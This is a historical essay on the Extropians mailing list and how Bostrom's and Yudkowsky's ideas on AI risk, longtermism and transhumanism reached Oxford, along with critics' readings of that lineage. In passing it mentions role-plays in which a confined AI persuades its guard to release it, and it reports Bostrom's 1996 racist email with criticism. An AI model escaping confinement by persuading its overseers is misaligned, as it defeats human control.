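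Bostrom's money came from James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology and written more than a hundred books. Martin had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and thought its researchers had become too specialised. In June 2005 he gave the university £60 million ($100 million) for an interdisciplinary school, though Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million. Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* gives no figure but calls it the largest gift in the university's history. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (August 2005) gives global warming and shorter working hours as examples of what the school might study.

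Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin was planning to pay for research on the future, and Bostrom went to the university's development office to make his case. People at the institute told a more dramatic story, in which the university seated rich donors beside interesting academics at dinner and Martin was "blown away" by Bostrom's talk of existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and that he could no longer remember which dinner was which. Martin died in 2013, so he can't confirm the story. In either version, Bostrom met Martin through Oxford and Savulescu, who had no connection to the lists, but he had been developing the ideas he put to Martin since his own time on them.

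Very little of Martin's gift went to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Sandberg puts its share at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, about 2 per cent of the £60 million. The institute began with enough money for three years and had only three paid researchers besides its director. At the 2005 exchange rate, £1.3 million over seven years is roughly $310,000 a year. The Singularity Institute, which was also small, raised $200,000 in its two-month campaign with Thiel.

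The two kinds of funders had different expectations. Academic funders expected academic work, and Bostrom's institute spent its first years on projects such as ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. He reprints a LessWrong comment in which someone at the institute made the same complaint and asked private donors not to hold that work against them. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books.

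Up to 2016, about 60 per cent of the Oxford institute's funding came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin, and 20 per cent from private donors. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who relied on the same catastrophe models might all go wrong together. Larger grants came later from Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by the effective altruism movement, which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Ord, one of the institute's philosophers, had helped to start that movement in Oxford in 2009, so the institute's best-funded period owed more to the movement than to anyone on the Extropians list.

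### Warnings that were already in print

People worried about intelligent machines long before the lists existed. In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the Singularity Institute's executive director, posted a timeline of early ideas on LessWrong under his screen name. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) runs from 1863, when Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines became their masters, to 1993. Muehlhauser said he wanted to reduce hero worship and show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. Several of his entries anticipate arguments that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Vinge had between 1998 and 2003.

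| Idea | Earlier statement in Muehlhauser's timeline | Where it came up again |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman machines must have the aim of serving people | Good, 1959 | Bostrom to Yudkowsky, December 1998; Friendly AI, 2001 |
| Machines that protect people too literally make their lives unbearable | Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, 1947 | Yudkowsky's question to Bostrom about the word "human", 1998 |
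| Build the machine first and let it solve ethics | Good, 1982 | Yudkowsky, 1998; in part, Bostrom, 2003 |
| Rival states race to build the machine | D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, 1966 | Vinge's replies to the essayists, 1998 |
| Intelligent machines are dangerous, but we may need them against other dangers | Moravec, 1988 | Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2001 |
| A confined superintelligence would talk its way out | Vinge, 1993 | Yudkowsky's role-plays, 2002 |

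An earlier statement of an idea doesn't prove that a later writer knew it. In 1970, thirty years before the Singularity Institute was founded, Good proposed an association to study the implications of superhuman machines, but there is no sign that the institute's founders were responding to his proposal. The evidence for Moravec's influence is better, because the Extropians told newcomers in their welcome file to read *Mind Children* before asking questions. The book is a plausible common source for the case Bostrom and Yudkowsky both made in 2001 for developing superintelligence early.

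Bostrom and Yudkowsky did change the argument. Moravec was thinking mostly of natural threats, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun, and he thought a bigger and more competent culture would be more likely to survive them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind Drexler's worry about another new technology, self-copying nanomachines, so it became important which of the two technologies arrived first.

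In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves could spread faster than living things and reduce the biosphere to dust. He thought that states might use them as weapons, or to rule without needing their people. He did not think a ban would work, because countries that obeyed it would leave the technology to those that did not. He wanted defences to be ready before the dangerous machines were built. Bostrom's "differential technological development" of 2001 is a general version of this idea.

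Bostrom and Yudkowsky also dealt with the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded with Christine Peterson. Yudkowsky rushed out the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May 2000 in time for a Foresight gathering, and Bostrom presented his paper on existential risks at another eleven months later. By 2011 Peterson was on the Singularity Institute's board of advisers, and Drexler was joining Bostrom's staff in Oxford.

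Muehlhauser gave the lists more credit than his own entries might suggest, writing that after 1993 people proposed "many important new ideas" on the Extropians list that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed. He didn't name any of these ideas. A fair candidate is Bostrom's 1997 puzzle about a superintelligence that can switch on its own pleasure, though Hanson took his answer from a book by Minsky. The list seems to have done more to make people defend and combine ideas than to produce entirely new ones.

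### The doomsday argument and future people

Some of the ideas Bostrom brought to Oxford had little to do with machines. One was the doomsday argument, which concerns what we can infer from being alive now rather than earlier or later. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in print.

Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that there are only two possibilities. Either humanity will die out after 200 billion births, or it will last until 200 trillion. You start out fairly hopeful and give early extinction a probability of 5 per cent. Now treat yourself as if someone had picked you at random from all the people who will ever live. If the total is 200 billion, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one half. If it is 200 trillion, your chance is one in two thousand. Since you are among the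 first 100 billion, you should revise your opinion:

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.98

A 5 per cent risk has become a 98 per cent risk, and you have learned nothing about asteroids, weapons or computers.

Most people feel that the doomsday argument must contain a mistake, but they disagree about where it is. The weak point is the assumption that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all humans, including those who don't exist yet. Bostrom wrote a primer on the argument in 1999 and returned to it in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). On his website he calls the argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason", and says that finding the flaw requires a general theory of how our own existence biases the evidence we see.

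In Oxford, Bostrom used that theory in a 2005 *Nature* paper with the physicist Max Tegmark on the risk that a physics experiment could destroy the planet. Others had been reassured that similar collisions happen all the time in nature and the Earth is still here, but people would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common. Bostrom and Tegmark instead used evidence on when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed late enough to suggest that such disasters are rare. Sandberg, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković later applied the same reasoning to other catastrophes that we could not have lived to observe.

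Parfit contributed an argument about why extinction would be so bad. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a war that kills everybody. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. The Earth will be habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of human history might come after the war if anyone survived.

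Bostrom made a related calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published while he was still a postdoctoral fellow. Every century that humanity delays settling the stars wastes energy that could have supported more lives, at least 10<sup>46</sup> of them in our own supercluster of galaxies alone, according to an estimate he quoted. Even so, he argued that utilitarians should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Stars and galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than 1 per cent of what is available, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is therefore worth more than settling the stars ten million years sooner.

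This conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist as heavily as people who do. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now will care more about the delay, since it could deprive those people of the chance of a longer life. Bostrom addressed this objection in the paper, arguing that such a person should also worry about extinction because it would kill the people alive now.

Ough traces longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, to Parfit, Bostrom and the economist John Broome. It is hard to say how much of Bostrom's thinking came directly from Parfit, because although the two shared a house, Bostrom could have read *Reasons and Persons* anywhere. Either way, Parfit's and Leslie's arguments belonged to academic philosophy, and Bostrom could discuss them with colleagues who had never heard of the Extropians.

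### What they wrote together

Bostrom also gave Yudkowsky a place in that academic world. He and Ćirković were editing *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which experts survey dangers from asteroids to totalitarianism, and Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters. On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky sent drafts to SL4 and copied the message to seven other lists, including those of the WTA and the Extropians (Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*). He wrote that he had little time left for editing but could still correct "any gross mistakes".

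Yudkowsky wrote a chapter about AI for Bostrom's book. He called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. The chapter became the Singularity Institute's basic account of its subject. Some of its central ideas were older. Muehlhauser's timeline cites the published version under four separate ideas, and the earlier statements he gives date from 1947 to 1970.

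The other chapter, which Yudkowsky advised people to read first, introduced psychology experiments on the mistakes people regularly make when judging probabilities, and related them to disasters. The subject also appealed to the Oxford group, which had begun to treat reasoning about very uncertain things as one of its main interests, alongside human enhancement and global risks.

Hanson launched Overcoming Bias on that theme in November 2006. Timelines credits the blog to Hanson, while Sandberg lists it among his institute's outreach work. Both can be right, since Hanson was a research associate at the institute. It was a group blog for several years before it became Hanson's personal blog. In 2013 Yudkowsky's institute published a book of the dispute he and Hanson had on the blog in 2008.

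The blog probably helped the Singularity Institute more than it helped Oxford. In 2009 the Institute described LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had started from his posts on the blog, as a key place for finding recruits. Many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the Institute through the site. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2003 that writing about rationality would bring him talented people, and a blog backed by Oxford helped him attract them.

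The two institutes had other ties. The encyclopaedia entry from 2011 lists Bostrom and Thiel among the Singularity Institute's advisers. Yudkowsky spoke at the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks held by Bostrom's institute, although AI was only one of several topics. The Oxford group held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, after Bostrom found that the AI chapter of a book on existential risk was growing into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In the comments on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong user later recalled joining a workshop on the unfinished book after that conference. Anna Salamon, who worked for the Singularity Institute, had prompted him to go.

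Carl Shulman also worked with both men. In August 2005 he played the AI's guard in another of Yudkowsky's role-plays and, like McFadzean, let it out. In 2013 he, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong published *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of a race to build AI in which each team skimps on safety to finish first. They worked out which conditions increase the danger of this kind of race, which Vinge had feared in 1998.

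Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. Ough treats their co-authorship as a symbol of Yudkowsky's ideas entering academia, though Oxford University Press had already published two chapters by him in 2008. The handbook chapter starts with a bank that uses a program to judge mortgage applications, where rejected applicants suspect that the program discriminates by race. If nobody can inspect how the program reached its decisions, it is hard to answer them. The chapter then turns to machines that work in many fields, and argues that their makers must build in a concern for the consequences because they cannot check every situation in advance.

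The rest of the chapter is about what people might owe to machines. It argues that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference that one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. The transhumanists' Declaration had included artificial intellects among the beings whose well-being mattered, and the same concern appeared here as a principle in a Cambridge handbook.

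## How participants, historians and critics read the record

Since 2014, when the Cambridge handbook published Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter, journalists, political theorists, hostile critics and a few former subscribers have written histories of the 1990s Extropians list. They largely agree about who took part, but they draw very different conclusions, and some argue much more carefully than others.

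### One seed

The writer Jon Evans made the boldest claim for a single origin. *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (Evans, 2022) traces effective altruism, the AI risk movement, "bizarre cults" and Bitcoin to the "odd seed" of "a teenage supergenius" joining a mailing list in the nineties. The teenager is Yudkowsky, and the story runs through the long Harry Potter fan fiction he later wrote to teach rationality. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) collects the seven-part series with updates on later events.

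Taken literally, the account that treats Yudkowsky as the source is wrong about Bitcoin. Finney was already a regular on the list, and Szabo had already written for the magazine, when Yudkowsky arrived in or after 1996. Neither needed him to think about digital money. It is more defensible to treat the list itself as the source, and Yudkowsky as one of several people it influenced.

In *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a writer who signs as Axios (unrelated to the news site) traces Bitcoin, rationalism, crypto-anarchism, existential risk studies and research on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities) to the community around one mailing list. Axios explains this influence by describing the list as a "distributed research environment", where cryptographers, economists, philosophers and others tested one another's ideas.

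The September 1998 debate supports the first part of this. Hanson, Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky tested each other's arguments more patiently than is usual on mailing lists. But Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed afterward and were having the same dispute ten years later. Crypto-anarchism also had its own mailing list, Cypherpunks.

The best-known critics of the list's descendants are Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wanted to know how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. They concluded that the values behind this goal are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, the movement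 to improve human heredity by controlling who has children.

This claim is about how ideas passed from one movement to the next, so it needs evidence that they did. Quarrels among the people concerned would not refute it. Only part of the bundle can be examined for the 1990s, because LessWrong-style rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism did not yet exist. Transhumanism and extropianism did, and in 1999 their adherents were already arguing about where one ended and the other began.

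Globaia's simplified online version of the paper lists people and organisations under each movement, following a table in the original. Globaia adds that not everyone associated with these movements believes all the views it describes. The warning is fair, but it means the table shows which circles people moved in and little about what they thought.

Ozy Brennan made a related complaint in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan described the bundle as a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and asked whether the label is informative. It does indicate that the same people often turn up in several of these movements, but knowing that someone is a transhumanist isn't enough to infer their views on, say, the moral weight of future generations.

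Sirius's introduction to an interview with Torres, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, is a small sign of how separate these groups could look from inside. He assumed his readers knew about transhumanism and the singularity, but asked whether they were familiar with the "eccentricities and extremities" of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Sirius was a longtime associate of transhumanism himself, and he usually responded to people who took such ideas too seriously with "are you for real?"

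### An agenda compared across thirty years

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, made the most detailed case in *Effective Altruism* (2023), where she calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She writes that the movement's founders belonged to an online subculture around Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Pearce, Hanson and Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for a cure for ageing. But she says this subculture formed in the mid-2000s, so the Extropians list of the 1990s is part of its background.

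In her account, the agenda is the main inheritance from the 1990s. She compares the aims in the first issue of *Extropy* (1988) and a 2003 Extropy Institute statement with the projects that the FTX Future Fund promoted in 2022. (FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer of effective altruism until it collapsed that year.) Her list includes space colonies, superintelligent AI, human enhancement, digital minds, prediction markets and private currencies. She finds the core of the agenda "strikingly the same" and thinks only the justification has changed, from enthusiasm for technology to concern about safety.

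Comparing dated documents is a much better method than collecting names, but the agenda has several sources. "Paradise engineering", which she includes in it, is Pearce's term, and Pearce came to transhumanism from outside and disliked the Extropians' politics. Prediction markets were Hanson's project. Much of the rest was in books that newcomers to the list were told to read.

Her most striking evidence is from 2002, when the Singularity Institute asked potential donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It added that the singularity was the most effective way it knew to turn a given sum of money into good for the greatest number of people. This resembles the way effective altruists argue, and it came seven years before Ord and William MacAskill founded their charity at Oxford. But Ord came to the idea through Peter Singer, and people who count lives saved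 per dollar can arrive at similar slogans independently.

Gleiberman also thinks the talk of danger was partly a tactic. She uses "inoculation" for the habit of admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it. Her evidence includes a 2002 strategy paper in which James Hughes urged transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe.

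The messages of the 1990s partly support Gleiberman's argument. When Bostrom announced the WTA, he promised to publicise risks and also sought academic standing. But his argument with Yudkowsky in December 1998 took place among fellow enthusiasts, with no outsiders to reassure, more than three years before Hughes's paper. A fear can be both sincere and useful, so Gleiberman may be right about what the language of safety did for transhumanism even if she is wrong about why people adopted it.

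### Whom to count

Most versions of the single-origin story depend on a short list of famous subscribers. The eleven names quoted in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* are roughly one in 180 of the original archive's authors. They were chosen because they later became well known, so their fame doesn't show that the mailing list was full of such people. Their presence alone also doesn't show that the mailing list made them famous, since a school with two thousand former pupils may have eleven famous ones too.

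A fairer test would also count people who shaped the field but never wrote on the list. Ough mentions several. After a period at Bostrom's institute, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Katja Grace began the project there that became AI Impacts, which surveys experts on what to expect from AI. None of the three is on the roll. A historian who traced today's AI safety research backwards would reach Oxford fairly often, but would not always get from there to the Extropians.

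Later fame also distorts views of who mattered at the time. The Observer's March 1995 report on the Extropians put Hanson first among their thinkers. Yudkowsky was about fifteen and had not yet joined. In September 2000 Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* described a group centred in California, made up of "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks", who wanted to push ahead with every kind of technology as fast as possible. A reader of either account would not have expected the list to be remembered for its worries about AI.

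Goertzel was a critic writing about the group as a whole, and he knew that some members had worries, since he was discussing those worries with Yudkowsky a month later. But his description helps correct the impression modern readers get from seeking out the threads about dangerous machines.

### A family that split

When the Roots of Progress newsletter suggested that the Extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much, More replied that most of current transhumanism "grew from the extropians" and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky "were participants". His claim is narrower than Evans's because it concerns transhumanism rather than AI risk, and it describes the two men as participants rather than disciples.

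Elsewhere in the reply More was less careful. He said, without giving evidence, that Finney and several other extropians had created Bitcoin, whose inventor used a pseudonym. He also said that such people "didn't use the term" extropian but had come from the movement. By that standard, almost any former subscriber's success could count as the movement's. He mentioned with pride his own Proactionary Principle, devised to oppose "the disastrous precautionary principle". By his own account, then, the movement's founder had moved in nearly the opposite direction from its most famous members, who had become known for their warnings.

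*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (2025), an article in an Italian journal of political philosophy, calls transhumanism "distinctly schismatic". It describes More as transhumanism's "self-proclaimed modern progenitor" and his attempt to guard his own version of transhumanism as futile, because more influential figures such as Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict its core tenets.

Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, who study the history of political thought at Cambridge, treat the liberal transhumanism of the 1990s as divided between More's rejection of the state and Bostrom's wish to regulate technology worldwide (*Cosmos-Politanism*, 2024). More wanted "a politics of individual behaviour" and dismissed even libertarian parties. A few Extropians would have kept a tiny state for police and money, but most preferred to abolish it and buy defence, policing and currency from private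 firms. In 1991 More's co-founder Tom Bell proposed settling the international seas, "the last free place on Earth", with a stateless community.

Bostrom, by contrast, thought that governments should subsidise beneficial enhancements and forbid harmful ones. He believed that only international cooperation could stop the spread of technologies able to destroy humanity. He also doubted that markets would fund protection against such risks, because most of the benefits lie in the future. Bell and Taillandier present his singleton as the furthest extension of this thinking. They note that Goertzel later attacked such ideas as "AI vanguardism", or rule by a few enlightened experts and their machine.

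This is good evidence that people who had shared a list in the 1990s ended up with incompatible politics, but the contrast may be slightly overstated. Bell and Taillandier picked one pair of thinkers for each period, partly because other scholars already considered them important and partly to show the variety within transhumanism, which made a contrast more likely. Sandberg, who worked for the WTA while urging the Extropy Institute to become respectable, would have been harder to place. Bell and Taillandier also write that "a group of Extropians" including Bostrom founded the WTA, which does not describe Pearce at all.

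Taillandier had told a longer story of change in *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, whose title refers to "Boundless Expansion", the first of More's principles. She sorts transhumanist visions of the future into libertarian, liberal and conservative ones. These include ideas of revolutionary change, gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and the reduction of existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive in the long term. "Conservative" is an apt word for people concerned with existential risk, because their main political aim is to prevent a loss.

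Her title fits the record as a description of emphasis, but less well as a sequence, because concern about the threat appeared early. In January 1997, when More's optimism still set the tone of the list, Bostrom was asking what a superintelligence would want. Drexler's warning about self-copying machines was older than the Extropy Institute. For a full history of the transhumanists, Ough recommends Elise Bohan's 2018 doctoral thesis, which he calls "rollicking".

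Bell and Taillandier start the history of transhumanism in Britain after the First World War, with the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Both were socialists who thought that biology would remake human beings once society had got rid of capitalism, and Bernal imagined replacing much of the human body with machinery. Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, followed in the 1970s, and More acknowledged him as a predecessor.

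Tracing transhumanism's intellectual ancestry further back makes it harder to infer a group's beliefs from those of its predecessors. Anyone who holds that Bostrom's institute took on the Extropians' libertarianism because he had once been among them should explain why the Extropians did not take on Bernal's Marxism. Later generations adopt some ideas and drop others, so a historian has to show that each one was passed on.

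### The reading that few people defend

Hardly anyone argues outright that the lists were only a meeting point for people whose ideas took shape elsewhere. The philosopher Alice Crary comes close, though she is as severe about longtermism as Gleiberman. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary 2023) begins longtermism's history with Ord and MacAskill at Oxford. She says it grew out of effective altruism, which was at first a modestly funded programme concerned with poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms.

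Crary and Gleiberman both published in April 2023, and they disagree about where effective altruism came from, perhaps partly because their purposes differ. Crary criticizes a philosophical doctrine, so she starts with philosophers. Gleiberman is looking for an agenda behind the doctrine, and she treats the early work on poverty as a stepping stone towards it. She writes that effective altruism's key architects were all "directly or peripherally" involved in transhumanism, but the word "peripherally" makes the claim very hard to test.

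On 29 November 1998, in a thread about transhumanist children, Yudkowsky told the list that he had read *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book by the science writer Ed Regis, when he was 10 or 11. The book introduced him to the idea that technology might transform life in the present, not only in the science fiction he had already been reading for three or four years. His moral was that it all starts with *Space Cadet*, Robert Heinlein's novel for boys. He had no obvious motive for inventing this, and his account puts his conversion years before he joined the list.

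Bostrom also developed his ideas largely in private. Ough dates the start to 1989, when a teenage Bostrom took a library book of nineteenth-century German philosophy to a clearing in a Swedish forest and decided to devote his life to study. He finished school at home and took a first degree at Gothenburg that combined philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI. In Ough's account, he emailed and met other transhumanists in what little spare time he had. Bostrom has described transhumanism as an outgrowth of "secular humanism and the Enlightenment", and Bell and Taillandier cite him as feeling closer to secular humanists than to the Extropians' "Californian spirit".

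Pearce and Ord both started from ideas they had found elsewhere, which helps make a reasonable case that the mailing lists were not the main origin. The weakest part of that case is Bostrom's account of his intellectual ancestry. He wanted transhumanism to be academically respectable, which gave him a reason to trace it to the Enlightenment rather than to a Californian magazine with a first print run of fifty.

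The Regis book that Yudkowsky read is also weaker evidence than it seems. Regis had written about cryonicists, space enthusiasts and nanotechnologists, the same people the Extropians were bringing together, so Yudkowsky had read about this group before he encountered it by email. Bostrom's ideas were not complete when he arrived, since he corrected himself on the list in 1997 after a single reply from Hanson.

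### Bostrom's email of 1996

Since January 2023, critics who use the list as evidence have been able to cite a message Bostrom posted there in 1996, when he was 23, in a discussion about offensive ways of communicating. According to Ough, he wrote that he had always liked "the uncompromisingly objective way of speaking", and that the more repugnant a correct statement was, the more it appealed to him.

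His example was the claim that Black people are more stupid than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people or think it right to treat them badly, and that from what he had read he thought their average IQ was probably lower than that of humanity in general. He expected most people to hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

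Torres, a former longtermist, found the email more than 25 years later. When Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it, he published it himself with an apology, and Sandberg posted the document on Twitter on 9 January 2023. Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated "this disgusting email". He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He said it was not his area of expertise whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism.

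Oxford held an inquiry into Bostrom's email. The online encyclopaedia entry *Nick Bostrom* quotes the inquiry as telling him, "we do not consider you to be a racist". The inquiry also found his apology sincere. The university closed his institute in April 2024, but the controversy over the email cannot have started the dispute between them, because Oxford had already frozen the institute's hiring in late 2020.

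The email shows what Bostrom believed in 1996 and that he was willing to say it to several hundred people. He seems to have expected this audience, more than others, to admire bluntness for its own sake. Only the replies could show whether the audience agreed with him. Bostrom remembers apologizing quickly, which, if he is correct, would fit with somebody having objected.

To show a lineage of ideas, critics would need a later argument that depends on the belief in the email. Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't depend on it, and neither does his case against Yudkowsky in December 1998. His 2002 paper on existential risks gives the critics stronger evidence. It included "dysgenic" pressures among the crunches, the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children, though he thought the process was too slow to matter before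 technology overtook it.

The older history also gives some support to those who link transhumanism to eugenics. Bell and Taillandier report that Haldane criticised the eugenicists of his day for presenting class and racial inequality as biological, but still wanted to prevent the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born. So there is a real link between eugenics and early transhumanism, which dates from the 1920s and which a historian could establish without the Extropians' archive. The email adds evidence about one man's attitudes, which matters for judging him, but the two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse.

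### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 four former regulars of the list, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky, met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate. Its writer, who watched the video afterwards, says he belongs to the transhumanist camp, "unapologetically" on the side of AI, and enjoyed hearing the same people discuss the same issues as in the 1990s.

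Yudkowsky held that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. He argued that nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's language models, and he now regards his own Friendly AI project as a failure. He proposed a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the result a success even if the bombing started a conventional war, as long as humanity survived.

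Max More worried about the opposite mistake. Everyone alive is dying of old age, he said, and AGI could help prevent that. Others in the debate preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. They wanted a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and software lawyers against harmful AI. Some suggested that people could keep pace with the machines by enhancing their own brains, which Yudkowsky doubted.

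Both sides spoke of existential risk, but one meant the risk of building AI and the other the risk of not building it. Bostrom's definition allows either use, since it covers lost potential as well as extinction. "We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the others. "We're not aligned." The old subscribers still shared a vocabulary, but they could use it to recommend opposite policies.

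That sentence partly supports the single-network reading and partly counts against it. The participants have known one another for decades, as one would expect of a network, but their agreement has not lasted. They did not agree much on the main question to begin with, since More and Sandberg had already argued against Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff in 1998. Yudkowsky has also changed his own mind, having argued against a ban on AI in 2001. His views at 21 were a poor guide to his views at 46, and a shared mailing list is a poorer guide to what two thousand subscribers would come to think.

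The debate is a small, non-random sample. Its participants were well known and willing to appear, and Bostrom and Hanson were not among them. The report of the debate often attributes views to "other participants" without naming them. The debate is therefore weak evidence about Sandberg in particular, the only one of the four who spent most of his career at the Oxford institute.

The discussion added a claimant to the old question of who first thought of the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom made famous. Both Sandberg and Yudkowsky said that they might have. Neither was sure, and their memories cannot settle the question without a dated message from before Bostrom's 2003 paper.
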